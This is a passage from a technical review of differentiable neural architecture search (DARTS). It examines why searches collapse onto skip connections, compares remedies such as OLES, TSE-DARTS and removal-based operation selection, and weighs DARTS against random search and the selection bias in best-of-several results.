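Jiang and colleagues tested their explanation on a single edge. They held the architecture parameters (α) on all other edges at zero, then tracked each operation's α on this edge and the validation loss of its output. During the search, the convolutions' validation losses rose while their α values fell. Gradient descent should produce this fall in α, so the rising losses are more informative. The test ran for about 40,000 steps, roughly twice as long as a standard search.

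The researchers repeated the test with the sigmoid from Fair DARTS and saw the same pattern. They conclude that the unfair advantage is not the fundamental cause, but the result does not justify that conclusion, because a skip connection can still help the supernet train even when the sigmoid removes the competition between operations. Skip connections also beat pooling and zero in their test. Overfitting cannot explain that result, since none of these operations has weights, and the researchers attribute it to skip connections preserving more of the input.

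One remedy, OLES, stops training an operation when it starts to overfit. It compares the gradient of each convolution's weights on a training batch with their gradient on a validation batch. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the training images still helps on the validation images. OLES measures this agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and averages it over 20 steps. When the average falls below a threshold (0.3 for CIFAR-10), OLES freezes the operation's weights for the rest of the search.

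In three searches on CIFAR-10, OLES found cells with a mean error of 2.41 ± 0.11%. On NAS-Bench-201, OLES reached an accuracy of 93.70 ± 0.15% with a threshold of 0.7. The number of skip connections stayed stable in searches of 200 epochs.

These results fit the explanation, but freezing the convolutions also stops most other changes in the supernet. A useful control would freeze them at a fixed or random time, regardless of overfitting. Jiang and colleagues compared four measures of gradient agreement, and even the least successful gave 90.59% accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, so avoiding collapse does not seem to require a very precise test for overfitting.

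The timing of collapse may help distinguish the causes. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) places the start of the problem early in the search, when convolutions still have nearly random weights but skip connections already give consistent outputs. The skip connections then gain an advantage that is hard for other operations to overcome. Overfitting should matter more later, once the convolutions have had time to memorise images, though both problems could occur in the same search.

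### Why several remedies work

Remedies based on different explanations all lower the error in the four reduced spaces:

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84% | 4.85% | 3.34% | 7.20% |
| Early stopping on curvature | 3.01% | 3.26% | 2.74% | 3.71% |
| Stronger weight penalty | 2.78% | 3.31% | 2.51% | 3.56% |
| SmoothDARTS (worst-case shifts) | 2.73% | 2.65% | 2.49% | 2.87% |
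| DARTS- | 2.68% | 2.63% | 2.42% | 2.86% |

The DARTS- figures are the lowest of three test errors in each space, while the other methods chose their cells by validation accuracy. This makes DARTS- look better by comparison. Its mean error in S3 was 2.65% in the test of β.

The collapsed cells in S1 to S3 contain hardly any convolutions, so almost any change that leaves more convolutions in the cell will lower the error. A remedy can therefore work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Wang and colleagues blame the rule that selects operations by the size of α, and they improve results without changing the supernet's training.

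Zela and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty on large network weights during the search reduced both curvature and test error. They count this as support for the curvature explanation, but weight penalties are also a standard treatment for overfitting, so the result supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation equally well. The gains depend on the task. In the original DARTS space, choosing among four searches with different penalties gave an error of 2.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.91% for DARTS, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%.

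Zela and colleagues found a particularly clear case of the supernet's error and the final network's error moving in opposite directions in disparity estimation, the task of measuring how far objects shift between two camera views. Without random distortions of the training images, the supernet had a validation error of 4.49 and the final network had a test error of 3.83. With the strongest distortions, the supernet's error rose to 7.45 while the final network's fell to 2.33. The distortions made the supernet's task harder, so its error was a poor measure of the architecture's quality.

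### Using training speed instead of validation loss

Fil and colleagues changed the objective itself. Their method, TSE-DARTS, updates α to reduce the sum of the training losses over 100 successive steps, so it needs no validation half:

$$\text{TSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \mathcal{L}_{train}(w_t, \alpha)$$

TSE stands for "training speed estimate", and a low value means that the network learns quickly. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) had introduced it as a way to rank architectures by their early training losses. The justification comes from *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020). The probability that a model gives to a whole dataset is the product of its probabilities for each example, given the earlier ones:

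$$\log P(D) = \sum_{i} \log P(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

The model predicts each example before learning from it, so every example first acts as a validation example. A model that quickly learns to predict new examples well gets a high total. The equation holds exactly for Bayesian updating, in which a model revises its probabilities after every example. DARTS fits the equation much less closely because its search goes through the same images many times.

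On NAS-Bench-201, TSE-DARTS reached 92.66% accuracy and avoided the all-skip architecture. In the S2 search space, it chose no skip connections. If skip connections usually win because they make the supernet learn faster, TSE-DARTS should select them even more often, since its objective rewards fast learning. The results fit the overfitting explanation better, because a search that scores convolutions on the images they train on no longer penalises them for memorising those images.

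Fil and colleagues suggest that skip connections are of little use in a supernet of only eight cells. When they used 20 cells, TSE-DARTS chose a moderate number of skip connections, and its best cell had a test error of 2.68%, compared with 2.73% for the eight-cell search. Standard DARTS collapsed even further in S2 with 20 cells, choosing skip connections for up to 16 of the 16 operations.

The new objective also has its own failures. On the largest NAS-Bench-101 subset, which has no skip connections among its candidates, TSE-DARTS reached 87.87% accuracy, compared with 93.35% for DARTS. Both methods chose mostly 3×3 convolutions, but TSE-DARTS arranged them in cells that were too deep. TSE also did not help DrNAS, another variant of DARTS. When Fil and colleagues retrained the selected cells in eight-cell networks, DrNAS had an error of 4.47% with its usual objective and 4.35% with TSE,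 a difference within the noise. In the full 20-cell networks, the error was 2.46% with the usual objective and 2.90% with TSE.

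## Do the architecture parameters show which operations matter?

DARTS keeps the operations with the largest α. This makes sense only if an operation with a large share of the blend is also one the network needs. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on supernets that DARTS had already trained, and concluded that much of the damage in a failed search happens after training, when DARTS picks the architecture from the α values.

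### Measuring strength directly

To measure an operation's strength, Wang and colleagues fix one edge of the trained supernet to that operation and leave the other edges as blends. They fine-tune this network until its accuracy stops improving, then record its validation accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the score would mostly reflect the disruption caused by deleting the edge's other operations. Repeating this for every operation on the edge gives a ranking to compare with α.

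They did this for three randomly chosen edges of one supernet and one randomly chosen edge in each of six others. The two rankings often disagreed, and some operations with a small α were among the strongest.

The mismatch was clearer in S2, the reduced space where each edge holds either a skip connection or a 3×3 separable convolution. The skip connection had the larger α on 12 of the 14 edges, but the supernet did better with the convolution on 7 of the 14, so the two criteria disagreed on at least 5 edges.

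In *IS-DARTS*, He, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the architecture from one DARTS search and repeatedly swapped the kept operation with the highest α for the rejected operation with the highest α. They then retrained each resulting architecture separately. If α measured importance, each swap should have lowered the accuracy after retraining, but the accuracies were in no particular order.

### Why a better supernet favours skip connections

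Wang and colleagues also explain why skip connections get a large α even when training goes well. Their starting point is an earlier finding about ResNet. Successive layers of a ResNet do not each compute something new, but gradually refine an estimate of the same feature map. Swapping layers in a trained ResNet therefore does limited damage. The researchers checked whether a DARTS supernet behaves in the same way, with VGG, a hand-designed network without skip connections, for comparison:

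| Network | What they swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Two layers in each stage | 92.69% | 9.83% |
| ResNet | Two layers in each stage | 93.86% | 83.20% |
| DARTS supernet | Two edges in each cell | 88.44% | 81.09% |

The supernet resembles ResNet much more than VGG. But the test is not conclusive. A cell has 14 edges, many of them in parallel, so swapping two of them might do little harm whatever they compute.

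Suppose that all the edges in a cell do estimate one ideal feature map, $m^*$, and that each edge has only a skip connection and a convolution. The skip connection passes on the input $x$, and the convolution outputs $o(x)$. Let $V_s$ be the variance of the skip connection's error, $x - m^*$, and $V_c$ the variance of the convolution's error, $o(x) - m^*$. Let $C$ be the covariance of the two errors, which is positive if they tend to go in the same direction. With shares $p_s$ and $p_c$ that add up to 1, the variance of the blend's error is

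$$p_s^2 V_s + p_c^2 V_c + 2 p_s p_c C$$

It is lowest when

$$p_s = \frac{V_c - C}{V_s + V_c - 2C}, \qquad p_c = \frac{V_s - C}{V_s + V_c - 2C}$$

The operation with the smaller error gets the larger share, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is the skip connection. Its output $x$ is the blended output of earlier edges, so it is already an estimate of $m^*$, while the convolution's output is only one part of the next estimate. As the supernet improves, $x$ gets closer to $m^*$ and the skip connection's share grows.

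The main text of the paper states that each operation's best α is proportional to the other's error variance, which leaves out the $C$ in the appendix's derivation. Since $C$ is subtracted from both numerators, it doesn't change which share is larger, but it can change the sizes a lot. If $V_c$ is 2 and $V_s$ is 1, the skip connection's share is 0.67 with no covariance, 0.75 with a covariance of 0.5 and 1 with a covariance of 1. Above that, the formula gives the convolution a negative share, which a softmax cannot produce. A positive covariance is plausible because the convolution works from the same $x$, and it would make the preference for skip connections stronger than the simplified version suggests.

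The argument also assumes that both outputs have the same scale, and that α minimises the variance of this error, whereas DARTS minimises the validation loss. Wang and colleagues argue informally, outside the proof, that $x$ is closer to $m^*$. They do show that the gap between the two shares widened as the supernet's validation accuracy rose. But both tend to increase during a search, and we would also expect a widening gap if the overfitting explanation were right.

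If the argument is right, the skip connection should have a large share of the blend during search, but it doesn't follow that the final network should keep the skip connection and drop the convolution.

### Choosing operations by removing them

Measuring strength directly takes a separate round of fine-tuning for every operation on every edge. Wang and colleagues therefore use a cheaper measure, called perturbation-based selection, which removes one operation at a time and leaves the others running. This disturbs the supernet much less. The procedure starts from a trained supernet:

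1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove one of its operations, measure the supernet's validation accuracy, and put the operation back. Do this for each operation on the edge.
3. Keep the operation whose removal lowered the accuracy most, and delete the others.
4. Fine-tune the supernet for five epochs.
5. Repeat until every edge has one operation.
6. For each intermediate node, remove its incoming edges one at a time. Keep the two whose removal hurts most, then fine-tune again.

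The method leaves out the zero operation. With seven candidates on an edge, it needs one round of fine-tuning per edge instead of seven. The whole search takes 0.8 GPU-days, compared with 0.4 when operations are selected by α.

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10. For the results in the last column, Wang and colleagues held every α at zero throughout the search, so all the operations on an edge had equal weight.

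| Search space | Selection by α | Selection by removal | Selection by removal, α never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| S1 | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| S2 | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| S3 | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| S4 | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

The gains are largest in the search spaces where DARTS collapses. In S4, the new rule chose convolutions on edges where α was highest for the noise operation. The variance argument does not apply here, since S4 has no skip connections. On NAS-Bench-201, the architectures chosen by α got worse as the search went on, while the new rule kept finding better ones in the same supernets.

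In the DARTS space, the 3.00% is the published error for first-order DARTS and is for one cell chosen from four searches. The 2.61% is an average over the cells from all four searches, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, so the comparison, if anything, favours the old rule. The new rule also lowered the error of SmoothDARTS from 2.67% to 2.54%.

Some of these gains could come from the fine-tuning between choices. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning but went back to choosing operations by α, which gave an error of 2.85% in the DARTS space. On these figures, fine-tuning accounts for 0.15 points of the improvement and the new criterion for the other 0.24. This split is rough, because the error varies by about 0.1 points when the same cell is trained repeatedly.

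### Later tests of the removal rule

In *Interpreting Operation Selection in Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022), Zhang, Huang and Yang compared selection by α with selection by removal on the same trained supernets. Over several searches in the DARTS space, the mean error was 3.02 ± 0.45% with α and 2.89 ± 0.31% with removal. Removal did better, as in the original result, but the gain was a third as large and well within the spread between searches.

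On the three subsets of NAS-Bench-101, whose candidate operations do not include skip connections, the lowest errors with the two rules differed by at most 0.11 points, and selection by α was slightly better in one subset. The removal rule seems to help most where selection by α would otherwise fill the cell with skip connections.

On NAS-Bench-201, Zhang, Huang and Yang confirmed the large improvement, from 54.30% to 89.63% accuracy. The chosen architectures still had skip connections on three of their six edges, while the ten best architectures in the benchmark average 1.2 skip connections, according to *Zero-Cost Operation Scoring in Differentiable Architecture Search* (Xiang, Dudziak and colleagues, 2021). The 89.63% accuracy is also only three points above the 86.61% average of random architectures.

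Xiang and colleagues point out that the variance argument also counts against the removal rule. If the skip connection's output is closest to the ideal feature map, removing it should disturb the supernet most, so the rule will tend to keep it. They saw this preference in the first round of choices on NAS-Bench-201. Zhang, Huang and Yang suggest a related cause: the skip connection's large share makes its removal more disruptive. Never training α keeps the shares equal, which would remove this second cause and may explain why it cut the error on NAS-Bench-201 from 11.89% to 6.20%.

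Another objection is that an operation can look essential only because the rest of the supernet has had no chance to adapt. The removal rule compares the loss before and after the deletion with the same weights. Zhang, Huang and Yang argue that it should compare the losses after the weights have readjusted. They estimate the effect of that readjustment without any fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss recovered} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, g^\top H^{-1} g$$

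Here $g$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights just after the removal, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting this amount from the rise in loss increased accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 from 89.63% to 91.84%. The formula assumes the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, but the gain suggests that the missing readjustment matters.

Removing operations one at a time also ignores how they work together. In *Shapley-NAS*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed operations from two edges of a NAS-Bench-201 supernet. Removing the skip connection lowered accuracy most on one edge, and removing the 3×3 convolution lowered it most on the other. Removing both together lowered accuracy by only 3.88 points, and removing a different pair lowered it most. An operation's measured strength therefore depends on which others are still present.

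Xiao and colleagues' alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among a team. It starts with no operations, adds them in a random order, and records how much each one changes the accuracy. An operation's score is its average change over many orders. In practice, they sample ten orders and stop each one early if too few operations remain for a stable estimate. They then scored 200 architectures by the average strength of their operations and compared the ranking with the benchmark's test accuracies. Kendall's tau was 0.526 with Shapley values, while the α values from DARTS had almost no correlation with accuracy.

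### Supernet accuracy is still the judge

The removal rule replaces α with the supernet's validation accuracy, which is also an unreliable guide to the final network. Xiang and colleagues measured how much this matters on NAS-Bench-201. For every operation on every edge, they looked up the best accuracy of any architecture with that operation in that place. They used Spearman's correlation to compare the ideal ranking given by these accuracies with the rankings from several scores.

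The correlation was weakly negative for α, but for the removal rule it was about 0.4 at the first choice and rose to 0.6 by the last, as more of the supernet turned into a single architecture. Making all the choices at once from the initial removal scores produced an architecture with 19.43% error, so the repeated fine-tuning is important to the method.

The direct measure of strength, which Wang and colleagues treat as the standard, also had a negative correlation. However, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned for only five epochs after fixing an edge, while the definition calls for training until convergence. They then trained three versions of a supernet for 50 epochs, each with a different operation fixed on the same edge. The versions with a skip connection or the zero operation were ahead early on, but all three ended with about the same accuracy. The supernet's many remaining operations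 could apparently make up for a bad choice on one edge. This check covers only one edge, but it also casts doubt on the evidence from S2, because a convolution that helps the supernet may not help the final network.

The accuracy of the retrained networks is the better evidence for the removal rule. Researchers still use versions of this rule. *Learning Novel Transformer Architecture for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) adopts a similar one after a pilot experiment in which α did not reflect how well the discrete networks performed.

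### Does the search need to learn α?

Fixing every α at zero removes the outer level of the bilevel problem, along with the second-order correction. The search then only trains a supernet that weights all operations equally and picks operations from it afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this did better than training α in four of the six spaces and almost as well in S3.

The exception is the original DARTS space, where the error was 2.87% with fixed α and 2.61% with trained α. Wang and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly there, but the 0.26-point gap is larger than the 0.24 points they credit to the new criterion. They give no standard deviation for the 2.87%, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, training α produced a better supernet to select from, even though α itself was a poor basis for selection.

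Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Shapley values only for the final selection. Freezing α lowered the error in S1, S2 and S4 (from 3.45% to 2.94% in S4) and raised it slightly in S3. But they got lower errors in all four spaces, between 2.42% and 2.82%, when they used Shapley values to update the shares during the search. Unequal shares can therefore be useful when something other than the DARTS gradient sets them.

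Selecting operations by α can still work well. SmoothDARTS does so, and with worst-case shifts it performs about as well in S1 to S4 as the removal rule. DrNAS, which learns architecture parameters but adds randomness to the search, comes within 0.01 points of the best possible accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. *α DARTS Once More* (2022) keeps the original selection rule but also trains the supernet to fill in hidden patches of the images. How much α shows about an operation therefore depends on how the supernet was trained.

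Xiang and colleagues applied the removal rule to an untrained supernet with random weights, replacing validation accuracy with a score for how differently the network responds to different images. The correlation with the ideal ranking on NAS-Bench-201 was as high as 0.77. In the DARTS space, a search took about 25 minutes on one GPU, and the average error was 2.64 ± 0.16%, close to the 2.61% from a trained supernet. The chosen networks were larger, with 4.7 million weights instead of 3.0 million, but size alone does not explain the result, since selecting among random architectures by number of weights gave an error of about 2.9%.

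## Does DARTS beat random choice?

A network with randomly chosen operations from the DARTS search space classifies about 97% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after full training. The published DARTS network reaches 97.24%. Both networks come from the same search space and use the same training recipe, so comparing them shows how much the search adds.

DARTS can be compared with random sampling or with random search. Random sampling draws an architecture, trains it and measures its accuracy. Over many draws, this gives the average accuracy for the search space and takes no search time. Random search draws many architectures, scores them and keeps the best, so it is itself a search method.

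Random search usually finds a better architecture when it tries more of them. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, trained 25,000 variations of ResNet. They repeatedly drew random samples of 100 and 1,000 from these and compared the best network in each. The best of the larger sample had the lower error 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues used small random baselines, taking the best of 24 architectures on CIFAR-10 and the best of eight on Penn Treebank.

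### Random search with a larger budget

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and tested two ways of scoring the candidates.

One version of random search used early stopping. It trained every architecture for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to a limit of 300 epochs. Out of 700 architectures, about 175 would reach 4 epochs and 3 would reach 256. Training took an average of 19 minutes per architecture, compared with four hours in the original baseline, so the search could try more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days.

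The other method was random search with weight sharing, which has no architecture parameters. It trains a supernet on one random architecture at a time, then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times with different seeds, retrained the four winners and chose one, as they did for DARTS.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over ten training runs of each chosen cell in the reruns. (Li and Talwalkar made some of their choices using test images, which may make their results look slightly too good.)

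| Method | Test error | Network weights | Total GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, published | 2.76 ± 0.09% | 3.3 million | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78 ± 0.12% | 3.3 million | 10 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 ± 0.08% | 4.3 million | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 ± 0.13% | 2.2 million | 9 |
| Original random baseline | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 3.2 million | 4 |

Random search with early stopping closed about half the gap between the original baseline and DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also report an error of 2.85% for this method, but that is the best of the ten training runs. The chosen network was a third smaller than the DARTS one, partly because Li and Talwalkar let random cells contain the zero operation, which DARTS never keeps. They suggest that excluding this operation might have improved their results.

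With weight sharing, random search came within 0.07 percentage points of the DARTS rerun, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors that could easily be chance. Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole procedure five more times and got errors of 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%. The average over all six runs was 2.92%.

The two comparable DARTS results, 2.76% and 2.78%, are both lower than all six. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance only one time in 28. The comparison somewhat favors DARTS, because the final training used settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned for their own cell. Still, these results suggest that DARTS has a small advantage of perhaps 0.15 percentage points. Most of its performance seems to come from the search space, the shared weights and a choice among four runs, all of which random search with weight sharing also has.

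Random search also needed some tuning to get this close. With the default DARTS settings, the four architectures it selected had a mean error of 3.45%, compared with 2.94% for four DARTS cells. Li and Talwalkar lowered random search's mean error to 3.03% by training the supernet for 150 epochs instead of 50, giving it 24 channels instead of 16, limiting the size of its weight updates, and scoring 5,000 architectures instead of 1,000. They note that it is unclear how much tuning the default DARTS settings had needed.

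### Random recurrent cells

On Penn Treebank, DARTS has no clear advantage over random search. A rerun of DARTS had a test perplexity of 55.9, compared with 56.4 for random search with early stopping. Random search with weight sharing had 55.5 on one run and 56.5 on another, so its two runs differed more from each other than either did from DARTS.

Tuning mattered less for language modeling. Using the DARTS settings, random search with weight sharing found four cells that averaged a validation perplexity of 65.9 after 300 epochs. The two sets of four DARTS cells averaged 65.1 and 66.0.

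Yu and colleagues compared ten DARTS searches with ten random cells, training each cell for 1,000 epochs. The DARTS cells had a mean validation perplexity of 60.61 ± 2.54, and the random cells had 60.13 ± 0.65. The averages were close, but the DARTS results varied much more. The best random cell reached a perplexity of 55.93 after longer training, close to the published DARTS result of 55.7.

### Comparing DARTS with the average architecture

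Yang and colleagues tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches and also drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space. They trained all 16 networks with the method's own recipe and calculated the relative improvement:

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{A_{method} - A_{random}}{A_{random}}$$

Here $A_{method}$ is the mean test accuracy of the searched architectures, and $A_{random}$ is the mean for the random ones. Both sets come from the same search space and use the same training recipe, so a better recipe gives a method no advantage over its baseline. The comparison uses every searched architecture, whereas the published DARTS procedure keeps the best of four.

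| Dataset | Images | Relative improvement for DARTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Objects in 10 classes | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects in 100 classes | 0.23% |
| Sport8 | 8 sports | −0.13% |
| MIT67 | 67 types of indoor scene | 0.10% |
| Flowers102 | 102 types of flower | 0.25% |

These numbers look small partly because the formula divides by accuracy, which is already high. If random networks average 97.0% on CIFAR-10, an improvement of 0.32% raises accuracy to about 97.3%, which removes roughly a tenth of the errors.

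The CIFAR-10 result is probably not due to chance. If accuracies vary between architectures with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between two averages of eight architectures each has a standard error of about 0.12, and the improvement is more than twice that. The negative result on Sport8 is weak evidence against DARTS, because that dataset has only about 316 test images. On average, the DARTS networks misclassified less than half an image more than the random ones did.

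The other methods did not reliably beat random sampling either. Of the 40 values for the eight methods, 13 were negative. P-DARTS, the variant that deepens its supernet in stages, was the only method with a positive value on all five datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that results vary more outside CIFAR-10 because researchers tuned most of the methods on that dataset.

Two other groups compared DARTS cells with random cells on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues each used a single training setup for both types of cell:

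| Comparison | Random cells | DARTS cells | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 8 of each | – | – | about +0.31 |
| Yu and colleagues, 10 of each | 96.48 ± 0.18% | 96.62 ± 0.23% | +0.14 |
| Chu and colleagues, 7 of each | 97.01 ± 0.24% | 96.76 ± 0.32% | −0.25 |

Chu and colleagues allowed at most two skip connections in each random cell, but this limit should make little difference. If each of a cell's eight operations is equally likely to be any of the seven non-zero types, only about one cell in ten has more than two.

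The average of the three comparisons, weighted by precision, is about 0.1 points in DARTS's favor, with a standard error of about 0.07. A single DARTS search therefore seems to find a slightly better cell on average than a random draw, but the evidence is weak and the three groups disagree.

### Where 97.24% falls among random architectures

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures with the DARTS recipe. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%.

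The published DARTS accuracy of 97.24% is 0.21 points above the 97.03% average of the 214 random architectures. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, about 18% of random architectures, or about 39 of the 214, would score at least as well as DARTS in a single training run.

Some of those 39 would be there by luck, because each architecture was trained only once, while the DARTS figure is an average of ten runs. The earlier estimate of noise between seeds implies that the architectures' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. On that basis, the DARTS cell would be better than about 86% of random architectures.

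But the published cell was the best of four candidates. If someone could perfectly identify the best of four random architectures, its true accuracy would average about 97.2%. Taken at face value, the DARTS result is about what a very good selection method would get by choosing from four random architectures.

The training recipe affects accuracy far more than the choice of architecture within this space. Yang and colleagues found a difference of more than 3 points between recipes, over twice the range among the 214 architectures. They found similar gains when they used the same recipes on ResNet-50, a hand-designed network. With the most elaborate recipe, the best random DARTS-space architecture came within 0.25 points of the best published result at the time.

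The choice of candidate operations also seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately inefficient version of the search space, with ordinary convolutions as large as 11×11 in place of the separable and dilated ones. The average accuracy of 56 random architectures was only 0.18 points lower than in the original space. They conclude that accuracy depends mostly on the hand-designed structure around the operations.

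Radosavovic and colleagues trained about 1,000 random architectures from each of five search spaces used by well-known methods, then compared the spaces after adjusting for network size. The DARTS space was the best, and the older NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were clearly worse. A method can therefore improve on earlier results just by searching a better space.

They also compared a DARTS cell with a network from ResNeXt, a hand-designed family. They had picked the ResNeXt network from a random sample of depths and widths, then widened it:

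| Network | Weights | Error with simple recipe | Error with DARTS recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 2.5 million | 4.90% | 2.75% |
| DARTS | 3.4 million | 5.21% | 2.63% |

The ResNeXt network had a lower error than the DARTS network when both were trained with the simple 100-epoch recipe, but a higher error when both were trained with the DARTS recipe. Switching to the DARTS recipe lowered each network's error by more than two points, while the difference between the networks was at most 0.31 points with either recipe.

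### Why was the original random baseline so weak?

These random baselines seem inconsistent. Liu and colleagues chose the best of 24 random cells and got an error of 3.29%, while the random architectures in Yang and colleagues' sample averaged a lower error, 2.97%. Only about one architecture in twenty in that sample should have a true error as high as 3.29%, so a cell selected from 24 should rarely do so badly.

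Yu and colleagues suggest that Liu and colleagues chose their random cell too early in training. When Yu and colleagues trained 32 recurrent cells, some of the early leaders later dropped down the ranking. Liu and colleagues chose their image classifier after 100 of 600 epochs. Early selection can explain why trying 24 cells helped so little, but probably not why the result was below average. Even a useless selection method would give an average cell. For the result to be below average, the early leaders would have to end up worse than the rest, but Yang and colleagues found a positive correlation between early and final accuracy.

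Differences in sampling might also contribute. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they drew their random cells. Yang and colleagues write that each edge in a cell receives one of eight operations with equal probability. If this applies to all 14 edges, a random cell has about 12 non-zero operations, compared with eight in a DARTS cell, so the random networks would be larger and could be more accurate. If it applies to only eight edges, a random cell loses one connection on average, which should lower its accuracy and make the results harder to explain. The sizes of the 214 networks would help show which reading is right.

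The training code may be a larger factor. Yang and colleagues used a later reimplementation of DARTS, while Li and Talwalkar built on the original code. Several results from the original code look low beside the 97.03% average for random architectures:

- The early-stopped random search chose from more than 700 architectures but reached only 96.97%.
- The six random searches with weight sharing averaged 97.08%.
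- The four DARTS cells averaged 97.06%.

DARTS cells also seem to have done better in the newer code. If the eight random architectures in Yang and colleagues' benchmark averaged about 97.03%, like the larger sample, a relative improvement of 0.32% puts their DARTS cells at about 97.34%, which is 0.28 points above the average for Li and Talwalkar's four. Differences in how the groups drew random cells could not explain this gap, because both sets of cells came from DARTS searches.

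A shift of 0.28 points would account for most of the 0.32-point discrepancy. The original random baseline would then be close to average for its training code, as expected if early selection was of little use. The 0.28-point estimate is uncertain by at least 0.1 points because it relies on small groups of cells. The shift also doesn't explain why Chu and colleagues' random cells did about as well as Yang and colleagues', while their DARTS cells did worse than Li and Talwalkar's.

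If the shift is real, the newer code would also raise the published DARTS cell's accuracy from 97.24% to about 97.5%, which would put it among the top few percent of random architectures. Comparing results from different training setups can therefore change whether DARTS appears to beat random choice, even when the written recipes look the same.

### Is the search space too easy?

If nearly every architecture in a space is good, even a perfect search method can't improve much on the average, so a small advantage over random choice doesn't necessarily mean that a method is poor. The best of the 214 random architectures had an accuracy of 97.56%, which would be a relative improvement of only 0.55% over the average. DARTS's improvement of 0.32% is more than half of that.

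In the original DARTS paper, Liu and colleagues noted that random search was competitive, and took this as a sign of how much search space design matters. Yu and colleagues made the same point in defence of the methods they tested. Yang and colleagues called for search spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones.

The largest version of NAS-Bench-101 has a mean accuracy of 90.93%, and its accuracies vary far more than those in the original DARTS space. Yu and colleagues ran ten DARTS searches in it and found cells that averaged 92.21%, more than a point above the mean. This is a larger advantage than DARTS had in its original space, although a few very bad architectures may pull the mean down.

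Random search is a harder test. The best cell from the ten DARTS searches had an accuracy of 93.02% and ranked 57,079th out of 423,624, in the top 13.5%. The best of ten random architectures would on average be in the top 9%. Yu and colleagues calculate the chance that DARTS's best cell beats all ten random ones:

$$\left(1 - \frac{57{,}079}{423{,}624}\right)^{10} \approx 0.24$$

A better search could beat random choice more often in this space. When Yu and colleagues replaced shared-weight scores with true accuracies, the chance of beating random search rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. They did not test DARTS this way.

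In the space of 32 recurrent cells, DARTS did slightly worse than random sampling. The cells it chose had a mean test perplexity of 68.74, compared with 67.21 for all 32.

*NAS-Bench-Suite* covers 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and many conclusions drawn from a few benchmarks did not hold on the others. DARTS is an extreme example. On NAS-Bench-201, it collapses and scores more than 30 percentage points below the average random architecture, while the variant that freezes overfitting convolutions comes within a point of the best possible accuracy. Gradient-based search can therefore beat random sampling by a wide margin when the best architectures in a space are much better than average, but the original DARTS does not do so reliably.

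## How much does picking the best candidate inflate its score?

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures, and the best had a test accuracy of 97.56%. It would probably score nearer 97.4% if trained again, because the top score out of 214 usually reflects some luck as well as a good design. The size of this selection bias depends on how many candidates there are, how noisy their scores are, and how much the candidates really differ.

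### The highest of several noisy scores

Each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise:

$$X_i = q_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the average accuracy candidate $i$ would get over many measurements, and $e_i$ is the noise in this measurement, which has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The score of a candidate chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest score tends to belong to a candidate whose noise was positive.

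The simplest case has $K$ candidates that are all equally good. Only noise separates them, so the highest score is the common quality $q$ plus the highest of $K$ noise values. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] = q + s \, m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

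| Candidates, $K$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_K$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Repeated training runs of one network are a real example of equally good candidates. The network from Li and Talwalkar's early-stopped random search had a mean error of 3.03% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The formula predicts that the best run's error should be 1.54 × 0.13, or 0.20 points, below the mean. The best run's actual error was 2.85%, 0.18 points below the mean.

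### An example in the DARTS range

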